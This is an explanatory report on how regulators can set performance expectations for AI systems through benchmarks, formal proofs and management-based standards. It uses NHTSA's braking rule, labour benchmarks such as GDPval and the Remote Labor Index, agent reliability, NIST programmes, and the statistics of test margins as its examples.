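# Benchmarks, formal guarantees and technical standards: how regulators can set performance expectations for AI systems

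## What it means to set a performance expectation for an AI system

A performance expectation states how well a system must do a task, under which conditions, and what evidence shows that it does. Regulators have written such expectations for brakes, smokestacks and food plants for decades, and they now have to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). They can ask the maker of an AI system for a test score, a mathematical proof, a documented process, or a mix of these.

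Take an invented example, a car with an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. A camera sends images to a neural network, a program that has learned from labelled pictures to recognise people. When the network reports a pedestrian ahead, a controller applies the brakes. The regulator could write the expectation for this brake in any of three ways:

- *A score on a test.* On a dry track, at speeds from 10 to 50 km/h, by day and by night, the car must stop without touching an adult-sized dummy in at least 198 of 200 runs.
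- *A property proved for all inputs in a set.* For every speed up to 50 km/h, and every road surface on which the car can slow by at least 8 metres per second squared, the car must stop short of a standing pedestrian whom the network reports at 15 metres or more.
- *A documented process.* The maker must list the ways the brake could fail, record where the training images came from, write and carry out a test plan, name the engineer who approves the release, and track crashes after sale.

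The proof needs only school physics. A car moving at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, travels *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before it stops. Suppose the delay never exceeds 0.2 seconds. The distance grows with speed and shrinks with deceleration, so the worst case in the set is 50 km/h at 8 metres per second squared, which gives about 14.8 metres. No number of track runs could establish that limit for every speed, but the proof covers only what happens after the network reports a pedestrian, not whether it will report one.

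### The parts of an expectation

Any performance expectation has five parts. The task is what the system must do. The operating domain is the inputs and conditions under which it must work. The metric is the rule that turns its outputs into a number, and the threshold is the value at which that number counts as acceptable. The evidence is whatever the maker shows to support the claim that the system meets the expectation.

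| Part | Test score | Proof | Documented process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Stop before hitting a pedestrian | Stop once the network has reported a pedestrian | The purpose the maker declares |
| Operating domain | Dry track, 10–50 km/h, day and night, adult dummy | All speeds to 50 km/h, deceleration of 8 m/s² or more, report at 15 m or more | The conditions the maker declares |
| Metric | Share of runs without contact | Gap between car and pedestrian at standstill | The maker's choice |
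| Threshold | 99% | Above zero in every case | The maker's choice |
| Evidence | Track records | The derivation, plus measurements of delay and braking | Plans, logs, audit reports |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of car safety, has a rule for automatic emergency brakes. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) includes NHTSA's answers to the carmakers who contested the rule. In track tests at speeds of up to 100 km/h, a car fails if it touches the vehicle or pedestrian mannequin in front of it even once. Two further tests check that the car does not brake automatically without cause.

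Carmakers fought hardest over the threshold. They asked NHTSA to allow contact at speeds up to 10 km/h. The regulator refused, having calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and one death. Carmakers also wanted a car to pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five runs out of seven, which would lower the threshold considerably. If runs are independent, a car that avoids contact 95% of the time will avoid it in all seven runs about 70% of the time, and in at least five of them more than 99% of the time. NHTSA refused this too. Its older brake standard allows repeat runs because human test drivers need several tries to get a car's best performance, but no human presses the pedal in the new tests.

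A threshold also depends on a forecast of what industry can do. In 2024 NHTSA judged its rule achievable by September 2029, partly because one tested car already met the requirements on most runs. The carmakers' trade association replied that no tested car had avoided the pedestrian dummy on every run at 65 km/h in the dark. Later tests support the association, at least on timing. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a notice of 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 because 2025 models still had trouble at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a road-safety group, called this "an unnecessary delay" (statement reproduced in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

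### Verification and validation

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification asks whether the system meets its specification. Validation asks whether the specification is the right one for the use. As Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, put it, verification concerns the product and validation concerns the fit between the product and its intended purpose. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for checking a model on held-back data while they tune it, which is a different thing.)

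If the invented brake stops for the adult dummy in all 200 runs, it has passed verification. But if most of the pedestrians cars hit are children running out from between parked vehicles, the specification was wrong, and a better score on the same test would not help. NHTSA accepted in its dispute with the carmakers that results on the road may differ from results on the track because a mannequin differs from a real pedestrian. Repeating the run with the same mannequin does not reduce that difference.

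A proof is open to the same failure. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving car struck a woman crossing the street at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object, or whether their paths would meet. The human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. A braking guarantee that assumes the software has correctly identified a pedestrian could have held that night despite the crash. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have prompted more testing after dark, which would have been a step towards validation.

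### Design, performance-based and management-based rules

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether the regulator steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

A design rule, also called a technology-based rule, applies to the acting stage and prescribes the means. For an automatic brake, it might require one radar and two cameras, and require the brake to apply full force when a collision is one second away. To write such a rule, a regulator must already know an engineering solution that suits every firm, so the firms have to be similar and the technology has to remain stable for a while.

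A performance-based rule sets a standard for the output and lets the firm decide how to meet it. NHTSA's track test is an example, because carmakers decide when and how hard the car brakes. Under such a rule, the regulator can know less about engineering but must be able to measure the outcome, or something closely tied to it, at an acceptable cost.

Management-based rules are for cases where the regulator can neither measure the outcome well nor prescribe one method for every firm. The firm must study its own risks, write a plan to control them and, under most such rules, follow it. The standard example is meat and poultry safety. Inspectors who checked carcasses by touch and smell could not find microbes, and plants differed too much for a single required process. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told plants to find the points in their own process where they could control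 a hazard, set their own limit at each point, monitor it and correct any breach. Government inspectors may read the plan and the records and take samples.

Under such a rule, officials still have to judge whether a firm's plan is good and whether the firm is carrying it out, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that "good management" is an ambiguous thing to enforce. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals shows how little such a rule can require. Firms must write a plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they need not follow it, and the public cannot see it.

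Coglianese and Crum cite studies of these rules' effects, in which food-borne illness fell after the food-safety rules came in and toxic air pollution fell in states with planning laws. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), written after a workshop of regulators and researchers, found no systematic study comparing performance-based rules with the alternatives. Workshop participants did agree that performance-based rules are weak when the harm is rare, because nobody can observe performance directly and firms must predict it with models. One participant feared "legitimate self-delusion" from firms that interpret their own models favorably. Fatal failures of an emergency brake are rare in this sense, and track runs serve as a proxy for them.

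In practice, regulators mix the types. US rail regulators prescribe a crash-absorbing design for passenger cars and also set how much of the impact the cars must absorb in crash tests. Performance-based rules also vary in precision. One might require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, while another might require it to keep them three feet from the rails. An inspector can measure compliance only with the second rule.

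Two of the three versions of the hypothetical brake expectation, the test score and the proof, are evidence of compliance with a performance-based rule. The third, a documented process, belongs to a management-based rule. A regulator who ordered carmakers to use a particular proof tool would be writing the remaining kind, a design rule.

### Why learned systems are harder to regulate

An engineer can work out from the drawings what an ordinary brake will do, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data. Bisconti and Galisai point out that makers often do not control all of this data, because they rely on third parties or on open collections with incomplete documentation. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to favour men from records of mostly male applicants, though nobody had designed it to do so. In the same way, a network that saw few wheelchair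 users in training might fail to brake for them. No line of its code would reveal the fault, so design rules could do little to prevent it.

The same model can also give different results on different runs, even with the same input and nominally the same settings. A laboratory can suppress much of this variation by fixing the random seeds and the versions of hardware and software, but the test conditions may then not match real use. Bisconti and Galisai would drop the requirement for identical outputs and have laboratories show that the measured property, such as an error rate, stays within stated limits when conditions change in controlled ways.

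Defining the task is a deeper problem. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted car brake can face the same performance test as any other brake, because its task is narrow. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can draft contracts, write code and give medical advice, so a regulator writing an expectation for it gets stuck at the first of the five parts, the task. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, treat this variety of functions as worsening the core difficulty in regulating AI. They recommend management-based regulation, with a few fixed requirements where the right response is obvious. For example, a chatbot that receives a request for self-harm instructions might have to point to a crisis line. Their argument is strong for general-purpose models but much weaker for the brake, since they accept that a performance test is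 enough there.

Evidence of performance goes out of date because a maker can retrain the network and send the new version to every car overnight, and because the roads themselves change. Even an unaltered algorithm can perform quite differently over time as new data come in, as Coglianese (2023) notes in *Regulating Machine Learning*. Repeating every test after every update may cost too much, so Bisconti and Galisai want standards to separate what makers can monitor continuously, what needs a periodic test, and which changes call for a formal reassessment. They would organize the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim to its support and that the maker revises after retraining. For example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency brake.

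### Who sets expectations

The main international body for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run together. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a committee that two European standards organisations set up in June 2021, drafts the standards that the European Commission has requested for the EU's AI Act. A maker who follows one of these standards gains a legal presumption of conformity if the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and in 2023 published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models and works with companies on voluntary standards. Sector regulators,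 such as NHTSA for cars and the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, have legal power over particular products, and Coglianese argues that AI needs several such specialised agencies.

### Four positions and three disputes

People who work on these rules lean towards one of four positions. Some want to build tests that resemble real use and hold systems to their scores. Others want mathematical proof wherever it is possible, because a proof covers every case in a defined set rather than the few that a test samples. A third group relies on technical standards to turn broad legal duties into steps that an auditor can check. These standards are documents of requirements and methods that experts agree on in a recognised body. The fourth group would have each sector's regulator set its own numerical thresholds, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be intolerable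 in medical diagnosis.

These positions can be combined, and the remaining disagreements are narrower. The first is whether scores predict performance in real use, which depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability its designers wanted to measure. The second is whether proofs can cover a whole system, including the camera and the road, or only the parts for which someone can write a formal specification. The third is whether legislators, regulators, standards committees or the makers should decide what level of performance is acceptable.

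## The case for measurement: how to build a benchmark that resembles real use

A tester can evaluate an AI system without knowing how it works inside, by supplying an input, collecting the output and applying a scoring rule. Engineers call this black-box testing, and most of the case for measurement follows from it. The same tasks can test a neural network, an older rule-based program and a human professional, so a regulator can compare all three on one scale. Developers can have their systems tested while keeping their code secret. Outsiders who have the tasks and the scoring rule can rerun the test and check the developer's result.

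Measurement also works for tasks that nobody can specify mathematically. No formula defines a good legal memo, but an experienced lawyer can read two memos and say which is better. A benchmark designer can sample tasks from many kinds of work and score a model on the sample, which partly answers Coglianese and Crum's worry that a general-purpose model has no single task to regulate. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, adds that a test can measure what a model is able to do before many people use it, whereas adoption rates and growth figures reveal a technology's effects late, sometimes by decades.

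All of this depends on the test's construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, however carefully the tester recorded it.

### The design chain

Bean and colleagues studied how the designers of language-model benchmarks handle this problem. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts then coded each paper on what its designers wanted to measure, how they measured it and what they concluded. The resulting percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and when reviewers coded 46 of the papers a second time, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also misses many benchmarks that companies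 release outside the conferences.

Designing a benchmark involves defining the phenomenon, choosing the tasks, sampling the items, setting the scoring rule and stating the claim. Bean and colleagues illustrate their advice with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems.

Building a benchmark starts with defining the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two papers in five had a definition that most experts would accept. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested term, and a regulator who adopts a test of harmlessness also adopts its designers' idea of harm. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers state what their definition leaves out and score the parts of a compound ability separately. For example, GSM8K's designers attribute the difficulty of their problems to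 both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a single score cannot show which of these a model lacks.

The choice of tasks largely determines whether a test resembles real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request. About a third used partly real tasks, for example shopping requests from real people on a mock website. Another 40.7% used tasks that their designers had at least partly constructed, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation. Constructed tasks can help isolate one ability, but the designer then has to show that the ability matters outside the test.

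Tasks can also measure skills they weren't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for exchanging data between programs. A model may lose the point for a misplaced bracket even if its answer is correct. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries. For GSM8K, where arithmetic errors can hide sound reasoning, they would let the model give its answer as an expression and have the scoring software calculate the result.

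After choosing a type of task, the designer must pick the items. These are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and the sampling method determines what the score can represent. Of the papers, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data were easy to get, and another 27.0% used it as part of their strategy. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators, for example, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will do with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling, or stratified sampling, in which the designer divides the possible tasks into groups and draws from each. A small set sampled in either way can have more construct validity than a large convenience sample, and it costs less to run.

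Benchmark designers also tend to choose scoring rules for convenience. At least 81.3% of the benchmarks relied partly on exact matching, where software checks whether an answer is identical to a stored one, while 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching suits arithmetic, but it cannot grade a building plan or a letter to a patient. Only 16.0% of the papers reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers of most of the papers cannot tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance.

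The chain ends with the claim, for which 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. Fewer than a third compared their test with a more realistic setting, and 32.4% compared the models with people. Claims also become broader as people repeat them. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. They offer designers a checklist and ask them to publish it with an explanation for each item they skipped. A regulator could require the same of any maker who submits a benchmark score.

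### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval is a benchmark built from real jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60% of tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and property managers, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

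Weighting tasks by total pay is sensible in a study of economic value. A regulator worried about injuries or wrongful refusals would have to weight them differently, because failures on a rare, poorly paid task can cause a great deal of harm.

The team then recruited professionals with at least four years in the occupation, and 14 on average, and screened them with an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each wrote tasks based on their own work. A task has a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product the expert made in response. For instance, an account manager's task might be to prepare a price quote in a spreadsheet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, with an average of five human reviews each. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

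Other professionals from the same occupation grade the work. They see the request and two or more unlabelled products, including one by the human expert, and rank them. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader judges its product as good as or better than the expert's. When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

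Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may sometimes have guessed which products came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so the outcome of many comparisons depends on who grades them. Presentation also affects the results. A prompt that told OpenAI's GPT-5 to check its work and its layout raised its win rate by five percentage points.

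Scores rose quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). A separate version of the test has a more recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, where Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1,866 Elo points. Elo is a rating system from chess that converts wins and losses between pairs of players into points. Those points cannot be converted into a win rate against professionals. When Brand and Burnham examined the leaderboard, an AI judge was comparing models only with each other, not with human work. Artificial Analysis (2026) also announced in September 2026 that it had re-anchored the scale. A regulator can therefore use an Elo rating to see which model is ahead, but the rating gives no fixed point at which to set a threshold.

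### The Remote Labor Index: finished freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, starts from jobs that freelancers had already done. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The final set, after several rounds of checking and some additions from other sources, contains 240 projects, including architectural drawings, product animations, music arrangements and data visualisations. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, while the median was 11.5 hours and $200.

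Each project comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. Three evaluators compare the AI system's deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed scoring rubrics for each project, but a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. Their metric, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI system does at least as well as the professional.

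When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Evaluators found corrupted files, missing parts and eight-second videos where the client had wanted eight minutes. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become more complex.

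By July 2026 the results had changed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. They tuned the judge on earlier models until its average matched the human verdicts, then applied it to two newer ones. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it put GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, between two and three times the human figures. With a regulatory threshold of 15%, both models would have passed under the AI judge and failed under the human evaluators.

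One of GPT-5.5's deliverables, for example, included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model beside it was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to inspect the 3D file in the right software to notice this.

### Why realistic benchmarks disagree

In February 2026 the best score on GDPval was 74% and the best on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. Brand and Burnham compare them with APEX-Agents, a benchmark by the recruiting company Mercor that covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

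| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them from experience | Freelancers had sold the work to clients | Experts wrote them, then revised them to be hard for models |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Typical output | Office documents | Images, video, 3D models, audio | Short text answers |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
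| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Grader | Human experts | Human evaluators | AI model with a rubric |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. Models can write some code in minutes that takes a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The type of output probably explains more of the gap than project length does, since models were generally weaker with images, sound and 3D files than with text.

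Both benchmarks leave out a large part of working life. GDPval excludes tasks that require conversation with other people, personal data or proprietary software. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, team projects and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Both give the system a complete request and one attempt, with no client to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance dropped when prompts were shorter and gave less context. Realistic tests also go out of date. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has passed, such as a forecast of the energy market for early 2025, which is easier to write once the period is over.

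Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, mostly in the form of workers delegating isolated tasks and checking the results. They do not think a high score would show that a model can take over a whole job. That reading seems right for regulators too. A score on price quotes and reports supports a performance expectation for those tasks, but extending it to other work requires further evidence.

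### Testing agents

Most of these systems are agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions such as opening files, running code or searching the web. A chatbot's score on an exam question depends mostly on the model and the prompt. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools and returns their results), the programs installed in the test environment, and the limits on time and money.

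These choices can outweigh differences between models. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it worked through a graphical desktop. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports a much larger gap on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls.

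Turn limits affect some models more than others. On GDPval tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns on average, while Claude Opus 5 took 60. A 30-turn cap would therefore interrupt much of Claude's work but little of Astra's.

The Remote Labor Index's set-up changed between 2025 and 2026. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026 each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a graphics processor where the task needed one, and a second agent that criticised its drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better set-ups as well as better models. A regulator setting an expectation for a product would naturally test the model in the scaffold that customers will get, but one who wants to know how much skilled users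 could get a model to do needs the most capable scaffold available.

Running a benchmark repeatedly can show how reliable a system is, which a single score cannot. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guide on automated benchmark tests, argues that evaluators should measure reliability separately from accuracy. The comment is based on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task.

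Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of attempts at a set of 100 tasks. Agent A completes the same 70 tasks every time, while Agent B has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. An ordinary benchmark would report 70% for both. Over five runs, however, A completes 70 tasks without a failure, while B does so on only about 17, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. A's owner can leave those 70 tasks to the agent and give the other 30 to people, but B's owner has no task that is safe to leave to the agent.

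The researchers at Princeton University call this property consistency and name three others. Robustness is whether the agent still works when conditions change, such as when a user rewords the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety, in their sense, concerns how much damage a failure does. In an accuracy score, returning a table in the wrong format counts as one failure, the same as deleting a company's database.

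They found that agents often coped well with technical faults such as a failed connection, but struggled when the same instruction was reworded. Most could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks and newer models may behave differently. However, their argument for repeated runs does not depend on the trend.

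Measuring reliability requires cleaner tests than measuring accuracy. Some of the stored answers in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, were wrong, so an agent that solved one of those tasks and said it was confident looked overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability scores for almost every agent. The researchers also read the full records of what the agents did, with help from an AI auditor, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which they could not have learned from the final scores alone.

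At $150 per project, five runs of the whole Remote Labor Index could cost up to $180,000 for one model. Grading would add roughly 680 hours of human work if three evaluators assessed each result and each evaluation took 11.4 minutes, the average in 2025. The Princeton researchers would still treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, at least for agents that act without supervision. They point out that 90% accuracy may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person checks but far too low for an agent that works alone.

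### Hidden test sets

Public test items can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Bean and colleagues expect this to happen even when developers act in good faith. They recommend that designers hold back some items for later use and check whether models have already seen the rest. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for this reason.

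The road map for NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, dated 24 July 2026, describes a closed environment in which NIST runs models on data that their makers have never seen (NIST, 2026). Participation is voluntary. Data providers supply an original dataset and a meaningful task, and learn how leading models perform. A hospital, for instance, could offer scans that it would never publish. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics.

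AITE is still very small. It began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in video. NIST plans to expand in four phases to hundreds of tasks, depending on its capacity and how many organisations join. A public leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with measures of uncertainty. For now, NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data or tasks, and it does not endorse any product it tests.

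Secrecy removes part of the appeal of measurement, because outsiders cannot rerun a hidden test or judge its construct validity for themselves. Brand and Burnham, for example, could examine only the ten public projects when they tried to explain why projects in the Remote Labor Index take people so long. A neutral custodian such as NIST reduces the problem but does not remove it. If scores from hidden tests are to carry legal weight, the custodian should at least publish sample items, the sampling method and the scoring rule, and let independent experts inspect the rest in confidence.

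### Assessments tailored to one use

A shared benchmark may not measure what a particular organisation needs to know. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework for this situation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, rather than a standard list of tests. NIST intends it for systems ranging from statistical models to agents.

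Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, sets out the four stages. Take a hypothetical hospital that is considering software to draft discharge letters:

1. *Articulate and organize.* The hospital states what it wants to find out, such as whether doctors save time without more medication errors reaching patients.
2. *Define and construct.* It decides what to measure and how. In NIST's vocabulary, it chooses "Events" and "Tools" that will produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure.
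3. *Apply and measure.* It runs the tests, perhaps first on old records and then with a few doctors on one ward.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* It works out what the results support, including where the evidence is too thin for a decision.

These stages resemble Bean and colleagues' design chain, except that they begin with a decision someone has to make. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, notes that the draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure can stop being good once it becomes a target. NIST's answer is to combine several methods and include real-world testing.

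NIST has tried combining three levels of evaluation on a small scale: tests of the model, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and field testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three scenarios, one of them a meal planner.

If two hospitals each tailor their own assessment, regulators can't compare the results and have to judge whether each design was sound. A rule that required a TEVV-Athlon would therefore be a management-based rule, with the enforcement problems that Coglianese and Lazer found in plans for food safety and toxic chemicals. A rule that sets a threshold on a common benchmark is easier to enforce, but only for tasks that resemble the benchmark. For the discharge letters, a regulator could require every hospital to run one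 shared test of medication errors and let each hospital design the rest of its assessment.

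## How much testing a performance claim needs

Suppose the regulator in the discharge-letter example requires the software to get the medication list right in at least 85% of the letters in the shared test. One product gets 425 of 500 letters right, exactly 85%. But the hospital will use it for thousands of other patients, and a different 500 letters would have produced a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. To hold the maker to the score, the regulator needs a claim about that larger set.

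Call the true share of correct letters *p*. Each letter scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so a single score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent scores add up, which gives *np*(1 − *p*) for the total over *n* letters. Dividing the total by *n* to get an average divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and *p*:

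SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The tester does not know *p*, so they use the measured score instead. For a score of 85% on 500 letters, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the margin of error is plus or minus 3.1 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.9% to 88.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many letters.

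A score of exactly 85% is therefore weak evidence that the product meets the floor. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the score minus 1.645 standard errors must be at least 85%. The multiplier is smaller because only errors in one direction matter. On a test of 500 letters, the product must get about 87.5%, or 438 letters, correct.

The stricter rule protects patients but fails some products that meet the 85% floor. A product with a true rate of 87% would fail the 500-letter test about 63% of the time. With 5,000 letters, the passing score drops to about 85.8%, and the same product would almost always pass. A regulator who writes only "85%" into a rule, without the number of items and the confidence level, leaves this trade-off to whoever runs the test.

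The formula is also unreliable on small tests. If a system gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many tests with known true rates and found that, with 100 items, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software includes. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

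### Shared sources and repeated runs

The derivation assumed the items are independent. Many benchmarks violate this assumption because their designers write several questions about one passage, or make variants of one problem by changing the names and numbers. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong.

GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a small mathematics model's score on it varied from one draw of 100 problems to the next. The score typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates, with 10 variants each. In the second case, the usual 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only about half the time.

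Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items per source, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for the templates. With 10 variants each, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. If the 500 discharge letters came from 50 invented patients, with the same *m* and *ρ*, the margin would grow from 3.1 points to 8.7.

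Grouping does less damage when the items within a source differ more. Qiu found a typical *ρ* of about 0.04 in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs from 12 code repositories. Even so, 40 repairs from two repositories provided only about as much information as 26 drawn at random. Testers can often correct the standard error afterwards. When Miller did so for a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error tripled. But a test built on one or two sources contains almost no information about how sources differ, so the correction fails when it is most needed. Qiu proposes estimating *ρ* beforehand from a pilot or from other systems' published results.

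Counting repeated runs as separate letters is a similar mistake. Running the 500 letters five times produces 2,500 answers, and entering 2,500 into the formula shrinks the margin to 1.4 points. But if the software treats each letter the same way every time, the extra runs add no information and the margin is still 3.1 points. Miller's solution is to average the runs for each item and then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across items, four runs halve the variance, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeated runs are needed to measure consistency, but they can't replace testing on new letters when the claim is about new patients.

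### Accuracy on these items and on the wider set

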